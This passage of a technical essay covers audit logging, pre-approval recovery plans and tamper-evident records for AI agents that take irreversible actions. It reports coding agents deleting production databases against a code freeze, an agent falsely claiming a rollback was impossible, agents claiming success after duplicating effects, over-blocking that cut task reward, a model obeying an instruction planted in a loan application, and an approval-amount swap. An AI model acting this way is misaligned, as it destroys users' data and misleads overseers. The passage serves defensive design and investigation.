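These faults were errors at the tool call. Mohammadi and colleagues did not kill the Atomix process, and they acknowledge that Atomix would not be safe if it crashed. It keeps its list of completed effects in memory, so it could repeat an effect that had already happened. For the closing email, a harness would need to combine the hold with a durable outbox like the one in *Cordon* and an intent record for the moment of sending.

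Holding effects doesn't make actions across several services succeed or fail together, either. If the harness held the refund, the deletion and the email until the end of the job, it would still have to release them one at a time, and the provider could refuse the refund after the harness had deleted the volume. The held actions therefore need the same careful order as before.

### Showing the way back before approval

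When an action can't be softened or delayed any further, the remaining safeguard is to have a person decide. That person can judge the action better if the request includes a plan for recovering from it. For vol-17, M. Ortega might see this request: "Delete vol-17? To recover, restore 1,204 files from archive/4417/export-1 to a new volume. The archive matched the volume at 22:09."

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a way to work out such a recovery path before a call runs. A person writes rules for each tool that changes something. A rule may specify an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, a compensation that loses something, or no way back at all. POLAR walks backwards through the proposed calls and looks for an inverse to each, which produces a candidate recovery sequence. It also gives each inverse a score between 0 and 1. The score φ of the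 whole sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

For a compensation, the score of a step is *w* × (1 − loss), where *w* is the author's confidence in the rule and the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. Suppose the agent proposes the export, the refund and the deletion together. The rule's author gives the export's inverse 0.95. The refund has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.855. If the rules list no way to restore a volume, the deletion scores 0, and so does the whole sequence. POLAR identifies the deletion as the obstacle. Without it, the sequence would score 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80 that Kang and colleagues used. If the author had set the refund's loss at 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the refund too. The result therefore depends heavily on numbers chosen by hand.

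A model may draft rules for POLAR, but POLAR ignores them until someone promotes them from draft status. Kang and colleagues describe the recovery sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. POLAR never executes the sequence, and their experiments did not test it after a crash.

The main experiment didn't involve human approval either. POLAR automatically refused any call that scored below the threshold. Across six models and three types of customer service, it raised the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. The reward for a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The reward measures whether the agent did the task, so it doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented. But a rule that blocks every irreversible action will also block work the customer asked for.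 For example, closing account 4417 requires sending an email, which can't be undone, so an agent under that rule couldn't close the account.

POLAR also has a version that searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and, if it finds none, asks for a yes or no. Kang and colleagues have no verified comparative results for this version. This check is too loose for an irreversible action, because a "yes" to an earlier question could count as permission to delete a volume. The harness should tie each approval to the exact arguments, as in step 2 of the write protocol.

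The approver also has to know when it becomes too late to withdraw her approval. Zhu and colleagues point out that some services check permission when they accept a request, and others when they carry it out. If the storage provider checks only on acceptance and offers no way to cancel, it will delete the volume even if M. Ortega withdraws her approval a minute after the harness sends the deletion request.

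## What investigators can establish from the records

If the storage provider deletes vol-17 after M. Ortega has withdrawn her approval, or the customer later complains about missing files, someone has to investigate. The engineer on Monday morning wanted to finish the job safely, but an investigator wants to know which actions took place and who took them. The investigator can't rely on the harness's log alone, because the people who run the harness may be under investigation.

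### Comparing three sets of records

The investigator can start by making three lists of actions. The intents and the completions that report success come from the harness's log. The effects come from the target services' own logs. If *I*, *C* and *E* stand for these sets, three differences between them matter most:

- *I* − *C*, the intents without completions, are interrupted actions.
- *E* − *I*, the effects without intents, are unlogged actions.
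- *C* − *E*, the completions without effects, are false reports.

Looking at all three sets together separates some further cases:

| Intent | Completion | Effect | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The records agree |
| Yes | No | Yes | The action was interrupted but took effect |
| Yes | No | No | The action was interrupted and has had no visible effect so far |
| Yes | Yes | No | The report is false, or the service's log has a gap |
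| No | No | Yes | Something acted without going through the logger |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The harness's log is damaged or altered |

Under the write protocol, a completion on its own means that a record has gone missing.

Xu scored the fault-injection trials in a similar way, counting an effect with no final entry in the runtime's log as "orphaned" and a reported completion with no effect as "lost". In 200 trials where the crash came before the effect, the full runtime never reported a completion when the effect was missing from the target. Xu controlled the target and could see every effect, which an investigator usually can't.

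The comparison depends on accurate matching, which works best if each request carries its action identifier. The investigator also has to count the effects, because one intent may have led to two refunds. An effect missing from the service's log proves little if the log runs late or omits some kinds of request. A false report isn't necessarily dishonest, since a tool may report success when the service has only accepted the request. The agent's closing summary shouldn't count as a completion, because the agents in Li's study usually claimed success even after duplicating an effect.

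### The account-closing log

Suppose the investigator obtains the harness's log for account 4417 and the logs of the archive, the storage provider, the payment provider and the mail gateway. Together they contain these entries for Friday night, in UTC:

| Time | Harness's log | Outside logs |
|---|---|---|
| 22:02:10 | Intent 1: export the data | |
| 22:08:30 | | Archive: 1,198 files stored for close-4417-a/1 |
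| 22:08:31 | Completion 1: success, 1,204 files | |
| 22:14:07 | Intent 2: delete volume 6b1f-0d92 | |
| 22:14:09 | | Storage provider: 6b1f-0d92 deleted, key close-4417-a/2 |
| 22:31:50 | | Mail gateway: closing email sent from the agent's mail account |

The payment provider's log shows no refund to this customer.

If the logs are genuine and complete, investigators can establish four facts. The storage provider deleted the volume in response to a request with the key from intent 2, so the interrupted action took effect. The archive stored six fewer files than the export tool reported, so completion 1 is at least partly false. Nobody had refunded the customer through this payment provider by the time the log was exported. The agent's mail account sent an email that has no intent record, so the harness's log doesn't cover everything that account sends.

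The harness probably sent the deletion, but this is not proved. Another program could have read the key from the log and used it, though only within two seconds. The customer has probably lost six files, but the export tool may have counted six files twice instead. Investigators cannot check which happened because the volume is gone.

Investigators can't tell from the records who or what sent the email. A second copy of the agent running without the logger, an old script, or a colleague with the same password could each have left the same entry at the gateway. Investigators also can't determine from the logs why the model proposed the deletion, because the model's explanation may not be accurate.

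The two-second gap is also uncertain, because the times come from different machines. If the provider's clock ran three seconds slow, its log would date the deletion to 22:14:06, before the intent record. The key is better evidence of the order than the clocks are, if the harness creates it while writing the intent record. A random key is better evidence than a readable one like close-4417-a/2, because nobody could have predicted it.

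### Detecting changes to the log

These conclusions also assume that nobody has edited the harness's log. Someone embarrassed by the deletion could remove the last line, and the log would then show only a successful export.

A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each record's hash covers the record and the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H computes the hash. The log for account 4417 has three records. If someone changes the file count in record 2, its stored hash *h*₂ no longer matches. If they recompute *h*₂, then *h*₃ no longer matches. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute both hashes, and the altered chain passes the check.

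To prevent that, the harness needs a key that the forger lacks. A keyed code, usually an HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation. The investigator needs the same key to check the codes, so could also forge them. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a private key to sign and a public key that can only check signatures.

| Protection | What the investigator needs | Who can still forge the log |
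|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | The log | Anyone who can rewrite the file |
| Chain with keyed codes | The log and the secret key | Anyone with the secret key |
| Chain with signatures | The log and the public key | Anyone with the private key |
| Second copy held elsewhere | Both copies | Anyone who controls both places |

Keyed codes and signatures alone do not reveal that records were cut from the end of a log, because the shorter chain is still valid. A gap there does the most harm in an intent log, since the last record before a crash is often an open intent. To detect the cut, the investigator has to learn from another source how long the log should be or what its latest hash was.

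A second copy can provide this if the agent's machine can add records to it but can't change or delete them. The copy could sit on a log server under a separate account, with a password that the agent never sees. Sending only the latest hash requires less data, but a hash can't restore a deleted record. If the storage provider keeps a reference with each request, the harness could also include the intent record's hash in that reference. The provider's log would then show that the record existed, in exactly that form, before the provider acted.

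Xu tested a chain with keyed codes. Xu planned 100 trials that would alter stored evidence, and 89 gave a usable comparison. In the other 11, either the alteration did not happen or its outcome was unknown. The full runtime detected the change in all 89 trials, and a version without sealing detected none. The full runtime correctly identified the altered record in 67 of the 89, and the result for the other 22 is unknown. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials.

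The zero is not very informative, because the version without sealing also lacked the function that checks the history and so could not detect anything. The 89 detections do show that the check works against someone without the key. Xu used a test key and states that the result doesn't extend to an attacker who has the key. An agent with shell access to the harness's machine might be such an attacker if the key is in a file there.

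### Janus

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines signed records with a rule called "evidence before effect". Under this rule, the log must durably hold the proposal, the decision on it, and any approval that the decision relied on before a step may run. The component that decides reads only the log, so when a person approves a payment, for example, the approval is recorded before the component makes its decision.

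An outsider can check the decisions later with only a copy of the log and a public key. The offline verifier checks the signatures and the chain. On a laptop, it checked a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes. A second tool repeats each decision from the recorded facts, without running the model again, and reports any that don't follow from them.

How firmly Janus enforces its rule depends on how the agent connects to it. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, Janus sits between the agent and the tool and holds each call until the record is durable. With Janus's Python library, the agent's own program carries out the action and is supposed to wait for permission, but Janus can't stop it if it ignores a refusal. The log would then contain the refusal, and only the payment provider's record would show that the money had moved, so an investigator still needs the third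 set of records.

Holding the call doesn't guarantee that it runs only once. Janus records an idempotency key but doesn't pass it to the tool in the Model Context Protocol route, so a tool that crashes midway may receive the same call twice.

Arslan tested recovery by killing the coordinating process at every transition in a set of scenarios, such as a refused step, a failed compensation and two jobs competing for one resource. Arslan did this 144 times in a version that ran inside one program and 81 times in a version that ran as a separate service. Each job resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a longer test, Arslan killed the log-writing process 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log's integrity. These tests did not include power loss.

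In another test, Arslan killed the main log writer while it was working and let a standby copy take over. The standby was accepting records within 185 milliseconds, but it had lost one of 40 writes that the main writer had already confirmed, and the log still passed verification. If a harness had sent a deletion after receiving that confirmation, investigators would see what looked like an unlogged action, even though the harness had followed the protocol. For irreversible actions, the writer should confirm a record only after the standby also has it.

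Janus's audit also missed a serious fault. An agent could request approval for an amount of 100, then change it to 1,000,000 before the person answered. Janus then applied the approval to the larger amount. The audit reported no problem because it checked each decision separately and every record was well formed. Arslan found the fault while designing an experiment, and later reviews found five ways around the first fix. An investigator should therefore compare the arguments hashes across the request, the approval and the intent.

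The experiment used invented loan applications and a lending limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions omitted the limit, it approved six loans above it. An agent without Janus paid all six, and the agent with Janus paid none. Arslan concedes that a three-line check would also have stopped those payments, and that Janus's contribution is the signed record of why each payment was refused. When the instructions included the limit, the model approved no loans above it.

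Janus can't verify the facts in a record. One application was for €40,000 but contained an instruction to report €4,000, and the model reported €4,000. In a later run, Arslan replaced the approving model with a program that always approves, and Janus paid out €4,000. An auditor would find a properly signed record of a permitted payment, based on a false amount.

Whoever holds the log writer's private key can also produce a consistent false history. Arslan has designed a way to deposit the log's latest hash with an outside party but hasn't built it. Keys can leak through simple mistakes. In one run, the agent's container could read the key of the program that was supposed to check its payments, though Arslan has since separated the keys. Nobody else has deployed Janus yet.

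Janus delays a step until its record is safe. Arslan cites NovaFabric, another system for signed agent records, which rules out such delays on the principle that capturing evidence "must never stall or fail the agent". That principle suits file reads better than irreversible deletions.

### Two databases that coding agents deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent run by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, according to a commentary by Vanlightly. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin also wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

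An intent record could have helped with that second mistake. Its recovery fields come from a table that people have checked, so Lemkin could have read there whether the database had a rollback, rather than rely on the model's answer. The record would also have preserved the exact command and the target database.

An intent record wouldn't have prevented the deletion. The agent had permission to reach the production database, so the harness would have written the record and then sent the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced measures to prevent such deletions, including automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

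The second case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The exact command survived, so the call was never in doubt, but after 30 hours Crane still did not know whether anyone could recover the data.

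Part of the difficulty was that Railway handled the same deletion differently depending on how the request arrived. In a forum thread about another customer's loss that month, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the web dashboard. Railway later restored PocketOS's data and extended that window to the programming interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

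The surviving command was already a crude intent record. A full record would also have had to name a backup in its before-image field, and the only volume-level backups were inside the volume the call was about to delete. Its reversibility field would have recorded that this route had no recovery window. Logging these facts would not have stopped the call, but a harness that refuses to delete a volume when its only backup is on the same volume would have blocked it.

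The three-set comparison wouldn't have flagged the deletion either. With a full log, PocketOS would have had an intent, a completion and a matching effect, which is the row of the table where all the records agree. The comparison finds only discrepancies between records, so it would miss a disastrous action that was fully recorded.

In both cases, the first answer about recovery was too pessimistic. The Replit agent wrongly said that a rollback wouldn't work, and Railway recovered data that its documentation described as permanently deleted. A harness should still class such actions as irreversible, because recovery isn't guaranteed. But asking the provider about recovery afterward is worthwhile, even if the action was recorded as irreversible.

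### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on this subject. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs must serve three purposes: identifying risks and significant modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and letting the organisation that uses it oversee its operation. Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the start and end of each session and the people who verified the result.

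Most agents that close accounts or delete storage volumes probably fall outside these duties, because the Act classes a system as high-risk by its purpose, not by the damage a tool call could do. A lending agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is covered. Financial companies must also protect logs "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access" under separate rules, as Arslan notes. A hash chain on its own would help them detect tampering but would not prevent deletion.

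In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can change this period. These duties don't normally apply to a storage or payment company that only receives the agent's calls. Such a company may delete its logs sooner, so an investigator who needs them should ask early.

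Long retention can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased, and deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. Janus encrypts personal details and destroys the key when the details must be erased, which leaves the chain intact. It cannot yet delete whole records that have passed their retention date.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

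The technical standards that are supposed to fill in the details on logging are unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. The first European standard published in support of the Act covers quality management instead, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

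Article 12 doesn't require the record to exist before the action, and neither do the general requirements in the earlier public draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Under that draft, entries about events should have timestamps and, where technically feasible, follow the order of the events. The draft lists a user's request and its outcome as separate reasons to write an entry, which resembles an intent and a completion. But the request comes from a person using the system and isn't a call that the agent is about to send to a storage provider.

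The draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, for example what it does when the log's memory is full. A company could answer either that irreversible actions stop until the log works again or that the agent carries on. A harness that writes each entry only after the reply arrives could have correctly timestamped entries in the right order and still have no entry for the deletion of vol-17.
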